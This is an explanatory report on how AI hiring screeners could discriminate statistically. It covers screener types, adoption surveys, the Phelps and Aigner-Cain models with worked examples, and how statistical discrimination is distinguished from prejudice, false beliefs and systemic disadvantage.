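# Cheap prediction and statistical discrimination in AI hiring screens

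## How hiring became a prediction problem

Statistical discrimination means judging a person partly by the average of their group, because information about the person is incomplete. An employer who cannot tell how well an applicant would do a job, and who believes that people of one sex, race or age do it better on average, has a reason to take that average into account. Many employers now leave the first judgement of applicants to a screener, a system that scores, ranks or rejects them before a person considers them. Screeners make predictions cheaply and in bulk, and a group average can make a prediction more accurate, so one might expect every screener to discriminate statistically unless someone stops it. Whether that is right depends first on what a screener does.

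### Between application and interview

Employers use screeners because they receive more applications than their staff can read. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, partly because AI tools have made applications so easy to send. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed one large vendor's records and found that the average position drew 2,404 applications. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports that AI filters reject the vast majority of applications.

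An applicant typically uploads a CV and fills in a form, and may also take a test or record an interview. Software turns all this into features, which are facts a model can calculate with, such as years of experience, a degree, the words on a CV or the reaction time in a test. To build the model, engineers give it the features of many past applicants, each with a label recording the outcome it should learn to predict. The label might be "the firm hired this person" or "this person's manager rated them highly after a year". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A new applicant has no label yet, so the model uses their features to predict it, often as a score between 0 and 1.

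Employers then have to turn scores into decisions, usually by setting a threshold. Applicants above it go to a recruiter. When applications run into the thousands, most of the rest are rejected without human review. Some employers use coloured bands or a ranked list instead, so the effective threshold is wherever the recruiter stops reading. Recruiters read further down when there are fewer applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

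Employers want to know how productive an applicant would be, but hiring models are trained on labels that measure this imperfectly. A model trained on past hiring decisions predicts whether the firm's recruiters would have hired the applicant, while one trained on performance ratings predicts how managers would rate the applicant's work.

Many automated filters involve no learning. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that almost half of the companies with a recruitment system used it to discard CVs with an employment gap of more than six months, whatever else the CV contained. Employers believed that people with recent experience tend to have better skills. The rule is therefore based on a prediction, but a person made it once, about a whole category of applicants, and the software only applies it.

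### Three kinds of screener

An **in-house model** learns from a firm's own workers or its own past hiring. It is attractive because its labels concern the actual job at that firm, but only an employer that hires in large numbers has enough records to train one. The model also reproduces the effects of whatever shaped those records. Fuller and colleagues include a warning that a firm with a male-dominated past will build that imbalance into any model it trains on its own historical data.

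A **vendor assessment** comes from an outside company that sells similar tests to many employers. HireVue, one of the largest such vendors, had over 60% of the Fortune 100 as customers in May 2023. At pymetrics, the vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied, applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The vendor trains each model with at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5, on average 58.2% of those who apply for a position. The label therefore amounts to playing the games like people who already hold the job, rather than being hired or performing well. The client influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples.

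A **prompted language model** is a general system of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, which the employer uses without training it. A recruiter, or software acting for one, pastes in a job description and some applications and asks for a decision. *Monocultural Biases*, a set of experiments from September 2026, covers two common forms of this request by having models choose between applicants and, as a check, rate a single applicant from 1 to 10. No hiring outcomes serve as labels. What the model has absorbed about jobs and workers comes from two stages of its developer's training. The first produces a base model, which only predicts text. The second, post-training, makes the model follow instructions and norms. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared 29 language models across 177 occupations and found that base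 models hardly responded to applicants' qualifications, whereas post-trained models responded strongly. The training that instills norms therefore also makes a language model usable for screening.

The boundaries are becoming less clear as vendors begin to build their products on language models. But the difference in labels still matters, because an argument about models that maximise accuracy on hiring data applies directly to in-house models and vendor assessments, but only loosely to a language model that was not trained on such data.

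### How many employers use them

The figure most often quoted for employers' use of automation in hiring is 90%. Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. In an article for Stanford HAI, the same researchers say that 90% use "AI screening tools". According to the trade publication HR Dive, the World Economic Forum estimated in 2025 that more than 90% of employers use "some form of automation".

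The 90% figure that Bommasani and colleagues took from *Hidden Workers* is weak evidence about AI hiring screens. For that report, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 business leaders in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020. Only 63% of the leaders' firms had a recruitment management system (75% in the United States), so the 90% must be the share of those firms that use it to filter or rank applicants. That is a little under 60% of all the firms surveyed, and perhaps 70% of the American ones. Many of the filters were simple rules, such as the six-month gap, and the figure doesn't measure AI use. It is also nearly seven years old and excludes firms with fewer than 50 staff.

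Recent survey estimates of AI use range from 18% to 87%, depending on whom the surveyors asked and what they asked about. The low figure comes from the best sample. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In the European Union, 20.0% of businesses used some form of AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu. Neither the US nor the EU figures are specific to hiring.

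The most useful source on hiring itself is a December 2025 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), an American professional body, of its panel. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in human resources. The 39% figure rose to 60% among organisations with 5,000 or more staff. The panel is unweighted, and SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. "Recruiting" also includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the share that screens with AI must be lower than 27%.

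Companies that sell help with CVs publish much higher numbers. Resume Genius polled 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members, of whom 87% used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen CVs. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 73% of 1,000 human resources employees said in March 2026 that they used AI in hiring decisions. These firms profit when applicants worry about AI. Their figures could also include recruiters who have tried a chatbot on a few CVs but whose employers have not adopted a screener.

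Probably about a quarter of American organisations with human resources staff used AI in recruiting at the end of 2025, with a considerably higher share among the largest ones. The share of applicants who face an AI screener is probably higher than the share of employers who use one, because large employers adopt AI more often and attract more applications. No survey here distinguishes between the three kinds of screener.

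### Cheap prediction

Economists have a reason to expect adoption to keep rising. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans, and Goldfarb 2016) argues that machine intelligence is essentially a prediction technology, so its economic effects will follow from a fall in the cost of prediction. By this reasoning, people will use more prediction as it gets cheaper, both in tasks where they already used it, such as forecasting sales, and in tasks that nobody had thought of as prediction.

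They compare prediction to arithmetic, which semiconductors made cheap. Cheap arithmetic first helped accountants and data analysts, and later changed photography, where arithmetic replaced film and chemistry. Their example for prediction is driving. Engineers had tried to write rules for everything a car might meet, and made headway on city streets only when they instead trained a model to predict what a human driver would do.

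In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb define prediction as using existing data to fill in missing information, whether about the present or the future. They describe recruiting as using CVs, cover letters, LinkedIn profiles and interview transcripts to predict which applicants will perform best in the job. In *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they explain that they adjust the price of prediction for quality, so a prediction that costs the same as before but is wrong less often counts as cheaper.

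In this account, prediction is only one part of a decision. Someone must also gather the data, act, and exercise judgement, which for these economists means weighing how good or bad each outcome would be. In a screener, the judgement sits largely in the threshold. Setting it at 0.5 rather than 0.3 means taking a view on whether it is worse to interview a weak applicant or to turn away a strong one. Gans and his co-authors expected human judgement to become more valuable as prediction got cheaper. One reader objected in a comment under the 2016 article that this fails when the machine predicts human actions, as in the driving example, because the machine then replaces the judgement too. The objection applies fairly well to hiring, because a screener trained on recruiters' past choices imitates their forecasts and their judgement together, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

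### Two prices that can fall

The cheap-prediction thesis does not specify what information goes into the extra predictions, which is the central question for statistical discrimination. Two different things can become cheaper.

One way to make predictions about an applicant is to guess from the person's group. Recruiters have always been able to do this crudely with little effort, by reading the name at the top of a CV and forming an expectation. Machine learning makes a more refined version easy. A model can estimate from thousands of records how much a group average, or a fact that tends to go with group membership, improves the forecast, and then apply that estimate to every applicant.

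Employers can also learn about the individual applicant. A work sample, a test or a careful interview used to take hours of staff time per applicant, so employers kept them for a shortlist. Software can now give one to every applicant. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers by the software company Greenhouse. About two-fifths said that AI interviews had helped them find strong candidates they might otherwise have missed.

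These changes have opposite effects. Easier predictions about groups make it easier for employers to rely on averages, but the averages add less when employers can also learn more easily about individuals. Learning about individuals can also get harder, because applicants have AI too, and employers learn less from a polished CV when anyone can produce one in a minute. More than half of the employers in the Greenhouse survey had added an extra human interview, which suggests that reliable information about applicants has become harder to get for some employers.

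### The argument in four premises

In this report, "default" means what a screener does when nobody instructs or constrains it otherwise. By default, an in-house model or a vendor assessment is trained for accuracy on the available features and labels, with no adjustment for group differences. Pymetrics tries to remove such differences from each of its models, so its scores are not a default. The default is harder to define for a language model, because its developer has trained norms into it before any employer writes a prompt. For these models, it means the model's behaviour as released, when the prompt contains no instruction about groups.

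The claim that cheap prediction leads to statistical discrimination by default rests on four premises. Premises 1 and 2 concern a single model, premise 3 extends the result to the whole labour market, and premise 4 rules out forces that might undo it.

1. *Group membership carries information about job outcomes.* Among applicants who look the same on everything else the screener can observe, members of different groups must still differ on average in the outcome it predicts. The outcome in question is the recorded one. If the label is past hiring, groups can differ in it because recruiters treated them differently, even where their work was equally good.

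2. *A model that maximises accuracy uses that information.* It may do so openly, with group membership among its features. It may also do so through a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome partly or wholly because it is correlated with group membership. Withholding the group from the model therefore does not settle the matter.

3. *Low cost makes the practice universal.* This is the cheap-prediction thesis applied to hiring, with the added assumption that employers who buy more prediction will buy the kind that leans on groups and not the kind that examines individuals.

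4. *Nothing in training, law or competition removes it.* Developers and vendors would have to leave the tendency in place, courts and regulators would have to tolerate it or fail to detect it, and rival employers would have to pass up the good workers whom a group average has marked down.

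## What economists mean by statistical discrimination

Premises 1 and 2 restate an argument that economists made about human recruiters half a century ago. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, introduced it with the example of a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The rule discriminates against the hotel, and the hotel's food would sometimes have been better. But the rule is still sensible if the traveller thinks the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time and finding out about each restaurant is too much trouble.

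In statistical discrimination, an employer uses an applicant's sex or race as a proxy for facts that would cost too much to gather. Phelps meant the theory to cover employers who don't dislike hiring black people or women, whereas the older theory of taste-based discrimination attributes discrimination to such dislike. He didn't claim to know how much real discrimination was of this kind, but added that it is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

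### The formula

Phelps also gave the idea a mathematical form, which Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, simplified. Each applicant has a true productivity, *q*, which the employer cannot see. The employer sees only a signal, *y*, such as a test score, which equals productivity plus noise:

*y* = *q* + *u*

The noise, *u*, is everything that moves the score but has nothing to do with the job, such as a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess. It averages zero and is unrelated to productivity. Productivity and noise both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The employer's best prediction is then:

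expected productivity = (1 − *r*) × group mean + *r* × individual signal

The group mean is the average productivity of applicants from that person's group. The weight *r* is the signal's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects true productivity and not noise (variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average):

*r* = variance of productivity ÷ (variance of productivity + variance of noise)

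The right weight is *r* because high scores partly reflect luck. Among people who score 20 points above their group's average, some really are that much more productive, but a disproportionate number were lucky on the test. If half the variance in scores is noise, their productivity is on average only 10 points above the group's average, so the employer should count only half of the 20 points. The weight ranges from 0 for a worthless test, when everyone is assigned their group's average, to 1 for a perfectly reliable test, when the group's average no longer affects the prediction.

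Aigner and Cain point out that employers could estimate all this by measuring their hires' productivity. Training a model on performance labels does much the same thing.

Suppose two applicants both score 60. One comes from group A, whose mean productivity is 60, and the other from group B, whose mean is 50. The variance of productivity is 100 in both groups. If the variance of the noise is 400, *r* is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2. The prediction for the applicant from group B is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52. The prediction for the applicant from group A is 60 however noisy the test is, because that applicant's score equals the group mean.

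| Variance of noise | Reliability (*r*) | Prediction, group A | Prediction, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2 | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 60 | 58 | 2 |

The gap always equals (1 − *r*) times the difference between the group means. To get a prediction of 60, the applicant from group B would have to score 100 on the noisiest of these tests, 70 on the middle one and 62.5 on the most reliable.

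### Why cheaper information has two opposite effects

The formula quantifies the two opposing effects of cheaper prediction. An employer who doesn't know the two group means, or doesn't use them, makes the same prediction for both applicants. Once software supplies the means at no extra cost, the gap between that employer's predictions rises from zero to 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the test, even though the test is no better than before.

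If better tests become cheaper instead, *r* rises and the gap shrinks from 8 points towards 2. Aigner and Cain expected this kind of inequality to decline as employers learned more about workers.

Better individual information also reduces what an employer gains by using the group at all. If the groups are equally large, the formula cuts the average squared prediction error, compared with a single line fitted to all applicants regardless of group, by 16% when *r* is 0.2, 10% when it is 0.5 and 4% when it is 0.8. A recruiter might not bother for 4%. But the gain stays above zero as long as the test is noisy and the group means differ, so an employer who can get it without extra effort still has a reason to use the group. Far more employers could therefore discriminate statistically while each applicant loses less from it.

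### Equal averages, unequal noise

Aigner and Cain disliked the assumption that one group is less productive on average. Economists usually define discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity, so it seemed odd to start by assuming unequal productivity. They asked what happens if two groups are equally productive but the signal is noisier for one of them. They had some evidence that signals could differ this way, since research at the time had found that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white ones. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, mention language barriers between employers and minority applicants as another possible cause of a noisier signal.

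Suppose both groups have a mean productivity of 50 and a variance of 100, but the test's reliability is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. If an applicant from each group scores 70, the employer predicts a productivity of 66 for the first and 60 for the second. The second applicant's prediction is 6 points lower because the employer attributes more of the high score to luck. The predictions are equal at a score of 50. At 30 they are 34 and 40, so the applicant from the second group benefits, because the employer also attributes more of a low score to bad luck.

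These gains and losses cancel out, so the average prediction is 50 in both groups. Aigner and Cain therefore held that Phelps's model contains no economic discrimination if employers hire everyone and pay them their expected productivity. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, separates two definitions that this dispute had treated as one. Individual-level discrimination means that two people with the same signal get different predictions because of their group. Group-level discrimination means that two equally productive groups get different pay on average. The noisy test by itself produces individual-level discrimination, but it produces group-level discrimination only if pay does not rise in a straight line with the prediction.

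With a hiring cutoff, an applicant's outcome no longer rises in a straight line with predicted productivity, because applicants below the cutoff get nothing, however narrowly they miss. In this example, about 16% of each group have a true productivity above 60. If the employer hires everyone with a *predicted* productivity above 60, it hires 13% of the clearly measured group and 8% of the noisily measured one. With a cutoff of 70, members of the clearly measured group are more than five times as likely to be hired. The low scorers whom noise would have helped still fall below these cutoffs. With a cutoff of 40, the employer hires 87% of the clearly measured group but 92% of the other.

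Aigner and Cain illustrate the point with an extreme case, a test that predicts performance perfectly for white applicants and not at all for black applicants. An employer who hires only people predicted to be above average takes half the white applicants and no black applicants, even with no preference between the groups. Aigner and Cain thought the example fitted college admissions better than the labour market, but a screener that can only accept or reject is rather like an admissions office, and employers with thousands of applications have to be very selective. Fang and Moro describe a related model by Cornell and Welch, in which employers receive more signals about members of the dominant group. As the number of candidates per opening grows, the probability that this group fills every position approaches one.

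How much this applies to a screener depends on its cutoff. Pymetrics recommended more than half of its applicants, a standard lenient enough for noise in a group's scores to help that group, at least until recruiters choose among those who passed.

Noise can also lower a group's average pay if employers dislike risk. The uncertainty that remains after the test is 100 × (1 − *r*), or 20 for the clearly measured group and 50 for the other, and a cautious employer would lower its wage offers accordingly. Aigner and Cain derived this result but doubted that it mattered much. They argued that large firms can absorb a few bad hires, that less cautious employers would bid up the underpaid group's wages, and that somebody could profit by designing a better test for that group. They also knew of no data in which low-scoring black workers earned more than white workers with the same scores, as the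 model predicts when the risk penalty is small. They concluded that statistical theories probably did not explain most discrimination in the labour market.

### Differences that the market creates

In the models so far, the groups differ before anyone applies for a job. Kenneth Arrow, who developed the statistical theory independently of Phelps, showed in 1973 that the market can produce the difference itself. In Arrow's model, as Fang and Moro describe it, workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers must pay to find out whether a worker is skilled. If employers expect few skilled workers in a group, they offer its members less for skilled work. Fewer of them then find training worth the cost, which confirms the employers' expectation. This is an equilibrium, a state in which employers' beliefs and workers' choices confirm each other, and two groups that began identical can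 end up in different equilibria. Coate and Loury (1993) later worked out this possibility more fully in *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes*. The argument assumes that employers can see a worker's group for free, must pay to learn the worker's true productivity, and already have beliefs about each group. If they could learn about individuals for free, they would have no reason to consider the worker's group, so in this model too, cheaper information about individuals works against discrimination.

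### An accurate average and an unusual person

Suppose that group B's mean really is 50 and that one of its members has a true productivity of 75. On a test with a reliability of 0.5, people like this score 75 on average and get an average prediction of 62.5. Equally productive members of group A get 67.5. The employer has the group averages right and uses them correctly, but the applicant from group B still loses 5 points, which is statistical discrimination.

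The loss affects members of group B at every level of productivity, not only exceptional people. Aigner and Cain showed that the average prediction for someone with true productivity *q* is (1 − *r*) × group mean + *r* × *q*, so it is 5 points lower for members of group B than for equally productive members of group A. They called this inequality "profoundly disturbing" but did not count it as economic discrimination by employers, because each group's average pay would match its average productivity. They mainly blamed unequal schooling and other disadvantages that arise before people enter the job market.

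Aigner and Cain also argued that the usual definitions are too loose. The economist Lester Thurow wrote that statistical discrimination occurs whenever employers judge people on their group's average characteristics rather than their own. But a test score also places an applicant in a group, everyone with that score, and some members of that group are better than its average. Similarly, an employer who pays all college graduates the same wage underpays the best of them. If that counts as statistical discrimination, so does every prediction made from incomplete information, which would make the term useless.

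The term therefore needs a list of categories, such as race, sex, age and disability. That list has to come from history, law and moral judgement, because the formula works the same way for any category whose averages differ. Onuchic notes that economic theories of discrimination offer almost no guidance on which traits define the groups. A model that marks down applicants without a degree and a model that marks down women may use the same arithmetic, but only the second discriminates statistically in the sense that matters here.

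The employer's belief about a group's average may also be inaccurate. Phelps allowed that this belief might come from experience with the two groups or from prevailing opinion, whereas Aigner and Cain assumed that competition would eliminate false beliefs.

### A test that is equally valid for everyone

Now suppose that the test has a reliability of 0.5 in both groups, and that the average scores, 60 for group A and 50 for group B, reflect a real difference in productivity. If an employer sets a single pass mark of 60, half of group A passes but only 24% of group B does.

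This is not statistical discrimination, because the employer has not used anyone's group membership. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) suggests checking for it by comparing the scores the employer requires from each group. If the required scores differ, a score that gets a member of one group hired can get a member of the other rejected. Here the required scores are the same and only the results differ.

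Unequal results can still be discrimination in a broader sense. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) defines discrimination as either treating people differently by race or treating them differently based on another factor that disadvantages a racial group without adequate justification. Under the second part of this definition, it matters whether the test measures something the job requires.

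Using one pass mark for everyone also makes the employer's predictions less accurate. A member of group B who scores 60 has an expected productivity of 55, so an employer who cared only about accuracy would require a score of 70 from group B. An employer who makes that adjustment is practising statistical discrimination. Aigner and Cain argued that, under these assumptions, equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against the higher-scoring group, whose members are more productive on average at any given score. Unless the test is perfect or the group means are the same, an employer cannot give equal treatment both to applicants with equal scores and to applicants with equal expected productivity.

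Suppose two groups are equally productive, but a biased test understates one group's productivity by 10 points. Aigner and Cain regarded such a bias as harmless, because an employer who knows about it can add the 10 points back. But the employer must know the applicant's group to do this, so a model that does not receive group membership as an input cannot make the correction directly. The correction also counts as statistical discrimination, because it uses group membership to infer an individual's productivity, even though it removes a disadvantage the test created.

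### Paying to learn more about one group

In these examples, every applicant takes a test whose quality the employer does not control, but real employers also choose how closely to look at each applicant. Economists call the study of such choices rational inattention. It assumes that people can learn as much as they like but that attention takes effort, so they focus it where it is most likely to improve a decision.

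Employers seem to ration attention by group. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2016) reports field experiments in two countries that tracked how much information people gathered about applicants. Employers put less effort into reading a CV when the name on it belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, while landlords sought more information about applicants with minority names. Both patterns put the minority applicants at a disadvantage. Bartoš and colleagues explain the difference by how selective each market is. An employer looking for a few outstanding people among many spends little time on anyone who seems unlikely to be one of them. Where most applicants succeed, the decision-maker looks hardest at those who might have to be turned away.

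This counts as statistical discrimination even if the employer would judge two fully read CVs the same way, because the employer has used the group to guess whether the rest of a CV is worth reading. It is also a new source of Aigner and Cain's unequal noise, because employers who skim one group's CVs make their own signal about that group less reliable.

*Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) combines this idea with Arrow's. In its model, an employer will promote either Michael or Wendy, who start out identical. Each chooses whether to work hard, which in the paper's numerical example raises the chance of being productive from 60% to 80%. The employer cannot see effort or productivity but can buy information about who is more productive.

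Suppose the employer expects Michael to work hard and Wendy not to. Promoting Michael is then the safer choice, and the useful check that takes the least attention is whether Wendy has clearly outperformed him. If she has, she gets the promotion 91% of the time. If they are equally productive, which happens more than half the time, Michael gets it 74% of the time. The employer loses very little by saving attention, since the promoted worker's expected productivity is 0.90, compared with 0.92 if learning about the workers took no attention. But working hard would raise Wendy's chance of promotion by only 8.1 percentage points, whereas slacking would lower Michael's by 9.8. If hard work is worth the effort for a 9.8-point difference but not for an 8.1-point one, Michael works hard, Wendy doesn't, and the employer's expectation is correct.

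Echenique and Li prove that this outcome is possible only when the employer's cost of information is in a middle range. If information costs almost nothing, the employer checks both workers properly. If it costs too much, the employer learns so little that neither worker has a reason to make an effort. A fall in the cost of information can therefore make discrimination possible, and only a further fall rules it out. An impartial equilibrium also always exists, but in part of the middle range the discriminatory one is more profitable for the employer.

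The result comes from a model of two workers competing for one promotion, so it does not show where real employers lie on this scale. It does show that the fall from 8 points to 2 in the earlier example depends on both groups getting the better test. If an employer raised the reliability of its test from 0.5 to 0.8 for only one of two equally productive groups, it would create a 6-point gap between their top scorers where none had existed.

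Automated screening should make attention more even at the first stage, because software can read the thousandth CV as thoroughly as the first for about the same price. Recruiters then decide which of the remaining applications to open, and they still have limited time and can see the names.

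## How it differs from prejudice, error and inherited disadvantage

Statistical discrimination is only one reason a screener might score members of one group below equally productive members of another. The gap may also come from someone's dislike of the lower-scored group, a false belief about it, or unequal treatment earlier in the applicants' lives. These causes call for different remedies, and only some of them put an employer at a competitive disadvantage.

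### Prejudice as a cost

Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination* gave economists their standard account of taste-based discrimination. Becker measured prejudice by how much a person would give up to avoid dealing with a group. Charles and Guryan (2007), in *Prejudice and the Economics of Discrimination*, write the employer's version like this:

employer's satisfaction = profit − *d* × number of black workers hired

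Here *d* is the discrimination coefficient, which measures the employer's dislike of black workers in money. If black workers earn a wage *w*, the employer behaves as though each one costs *w* + *d*.

Suppose that black and white workers are equally productive, but white workers earn $20 an hour and black workers $18. An employer with a coefficient of $1 treats black workers as costing $19, and hires them. An employer with a coefficient of $3 treats them as costing $21, and so hires white workers and pays $2 an hour more for the same work. The $2 wage gap equals the coefficient of the employer who is indifferent between the two groups. More prejudiced employers don't affect the gap, because black workers don't work for them. Consistent with this, Charles and Guryan (2008), in *Prejudice and Wages*, found that black workers' relative wages were lower in US states where the least prejudiced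 white people were more prejudiced than their counterparts in other states, but did not vary with the views of the most prejudiced. They attributed about a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice.

Using an accurate group average improves an employer's predictions, whereas in Becker's model a prejudiced employer loses money because unprejudiced firms can hire equally good workers for less. In a competitive market, the unprejudiced firms should expand until no prejudiced ones remain. Kenneth Arrow therefore complained that the model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain".

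Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, followed up on 139 New York employers to which matched black, white and Latino men had applied for jobs in 2004. By 2010, 36% of the employers who had discriminated against the black applicant had closed, compared with 17% of the rest. But only 33 employers were classified as discriminating, and a single set of applications is weak evidence for that classification. Pager also pointed out that managers who hire on gut feeling may run the rest of the business badly too.

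Competition can also fail to remove prejudice. Unprejudiced firms may find it expensive to expand, and workers may find these firms hard to find. Charles and Guryan add that prejudiced owners who leave the market remain prejudiced in whatever they do next, such as working for someone else. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, considered employees and customers far more important sources of discrimination than employers. If customers prefer white salespeople, an employer who favors white applicants may lose no profit.

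Becker's encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* describes an exception in which employers lose nothing by refusing to hire members of a minority. This happens when a minimum wage or an equal-pay law keeps the minority's wages from falling, so hiring its members no longer saves money. An employer that advertises one salary and receives thousands of applications is in much the same position. It can reject every applicant from a small group and still fill the job with someone about as good, at the same pay.

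### False beliefs and earlier disadvantage

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) argues that economists had overlooked a third possibility. An employer who doesn't dislike a group may still mark its members down because of a false belief about the group's average, its spread, or how much a signal reveals about its members. The belief might come from a stereotype or from ordinary ignorance. For example, an employer could know the average for a whole population without knowing that unusually able members of one group apply for this job. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018, only seven tested whether beliefs were accurate.

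A screening model can make the same mistake. If it learned a group's average from old or unrepresentative records, it applies that average just as it would a correct one.

Unequal results may also come from the applicant's record. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) distinguishes direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group, from systemic discrimination, in which equally qualified people get different results because their other characteristics differ. Its example is the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma from everyone who wanted to transfer between jobs, but discrimination in schooling had left fewer black workers with diplomas, and the diploma had no bearing on whether they could do the work.

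In that case the signal was misleading. Poor schooling can also make people actually less productive, and Bohren, Hull and Imas count this as systemic discrimination too, if the researcher compares people who were equally qualified before the schooling. Statistical and systemic discrimination can therefore overlap, as when an employer relies on an accurate average that is itself the result of earlier discrimination.

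### Whether a model can have a taste

In Becker's sense, an employer has a taste for discrimination if they are willing to give something up to avoid a group. A model with standard training has no such taste, because its only objective is to match its labels. But it can still reproduce a recruiter's preferences if the labels come from that recruiter's decisions.

Suppose groups A and B are equally productive, but a recruiter who dislikes group B hires anyone from group A who scores at least 60 on a test and requires 65 from group B. An engineer trains a model on these decisions and includes group membership among the features. The model makes the fewest errors by learning both thresholds, so it will recommend an applicant from group A who scores 62 and reject one from group B with the same score. The model is perfectly accurate when measured against its labels, but the employer misses out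 on productive workers, and continues to do so after the recruiter has left.

Bohren, Hull and Imas observed the human equivalent in a laboratory experiment. Participants playing recruiters saw workers' performance on a task and made them wage offers. Men and women had performed equally well, but the recruiters offered women less. Other participants, playing hiring managers, then saw only each worker's gender and the recruiter's offer. The managers discriminated directly, paying women less than men with the same offer, but most of the gap in what they paid came from the recruiters' lower offers to women, which the managers treated as evidence of ability.

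In another of their experiments, experienced hiring managers rated CVs on which black applicants had less work experience, in proportion to the discrimination that an earlier field study had measured. The managers rated the black applicants lower, mostly because of the missing experience, even though the researchers had warned them that employers' callback rates could differ by race.

Training a screening model on job performance instead of past hiring decisions removes recruiters' prejudice from the label, but may replace it with managers' prejudice. Bohren and colleagues cite research on grocery workers in which bias on the job distorted even measured productivity.

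A developer can also build something like a taste into a model on purpose, for example by adding a penalty for unequal selection rates. The penalty makes the results more equal but reduces the model's accuracy somewhat. Bohren and colleagues classify any group-specific hiring threshold as a preference, whatever the motive, and caution against equating such preferences with hostility. For example, an employer may set a lower threshold for one group because it seems fair.

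### Four screeners with the same gap

Two hypothetical applicants, one from group A and one from group B, each have a true productivity of 60. They take a test with a reliability of 0.5, and luck does not affect their scores. Four hypothetical screeners all predict 60 for the group A applicant and 55 for the group B applicant, but for different reasons. The table also shows the gap that would remain if the test's reliability rose to 0.8.

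| Cause | How the gap arises | Gap at reliability 0.8 | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate statistical discrimination | The group means really are 60 and 50, and the screener uses them | 2 | A perfect test, or not using the group or its proxies |
| Inaccurate statistical discrimination | Both means are 60, but the screener uses an estimate of 50 for group B | 2 | A correct estimate |
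| Taste carried by the label | Both means are 60, but recruiters took 5 points off every rating they gave group B | 5 | A different label |
| Systemic discrimination | Both means are 60 and the screener ignores the group, but the test understates group B by 10 points | 8 | An unbiased test, or a correction that uses the group |

In the first two rows, the better test shrinks the gap as Phelps's formula predicts, whether the low mean is true or false. The recruiters' 5-point deduction doesn't depend on the test, so it stays the same. When the test itself is biased, higher reliability makes things worse, because the screener then relies more on a score that is 10 points too low. (Reliability, as defined here, measures only random noise within each group, so a test can be both highly reliable and biased.)

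Adding representative training data would help the screener with the wrong estimate, but it would only make the screener trained on recruiters' ratings copy the recruiters more exactly.

A correspondence experiment, which compares otherwise identical applications from the two groups, would not separate these causes. It would show the same 5-point gap in the first three rows and none in the last, because the biased test distorts the scores before the screener sees them. Bohren and colleagues prove that a taste alone, or a difference in beliefs alone, can explain any pattern of unequal treatment such an experiment detects.

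### Tests for the cause, and how they fail

One way to distinguish taste from beliefs about the group is to give the decision-maker more information about each applicant. A gap caused by beliefs should shrink, and any gap that would remain with unlimited information is due to taste. Bohren and colleagues show that this method works when the extra information is of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. It then measures taste, though it doesn't show whether the beliefs were accurate. The method fails when the extra information is of a different kind. For example, an employer who sees a test score as well as a degree may think that degrees are more informative about men and test scores more informative about women. The gap can then grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to taste.

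Researchers can also look at how people perform once hired. If an employer demands more of group B, the group B workers who only just got in should outperform the group A workers who only just got in. Average performance across everyone hired is easier to obtain but can give the wrong answer, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose that productivity averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in both, and that the employer can see it perfectly. The employer hires people from group A at 60 or above but requires 62 from group B. The average productivity of those hired is then 68 in group A and just under 67 in group B. Judged by these averages, the employer seems to favour group B, even though it holds that group to a higher standard, because more of group A lies far above the threshold.

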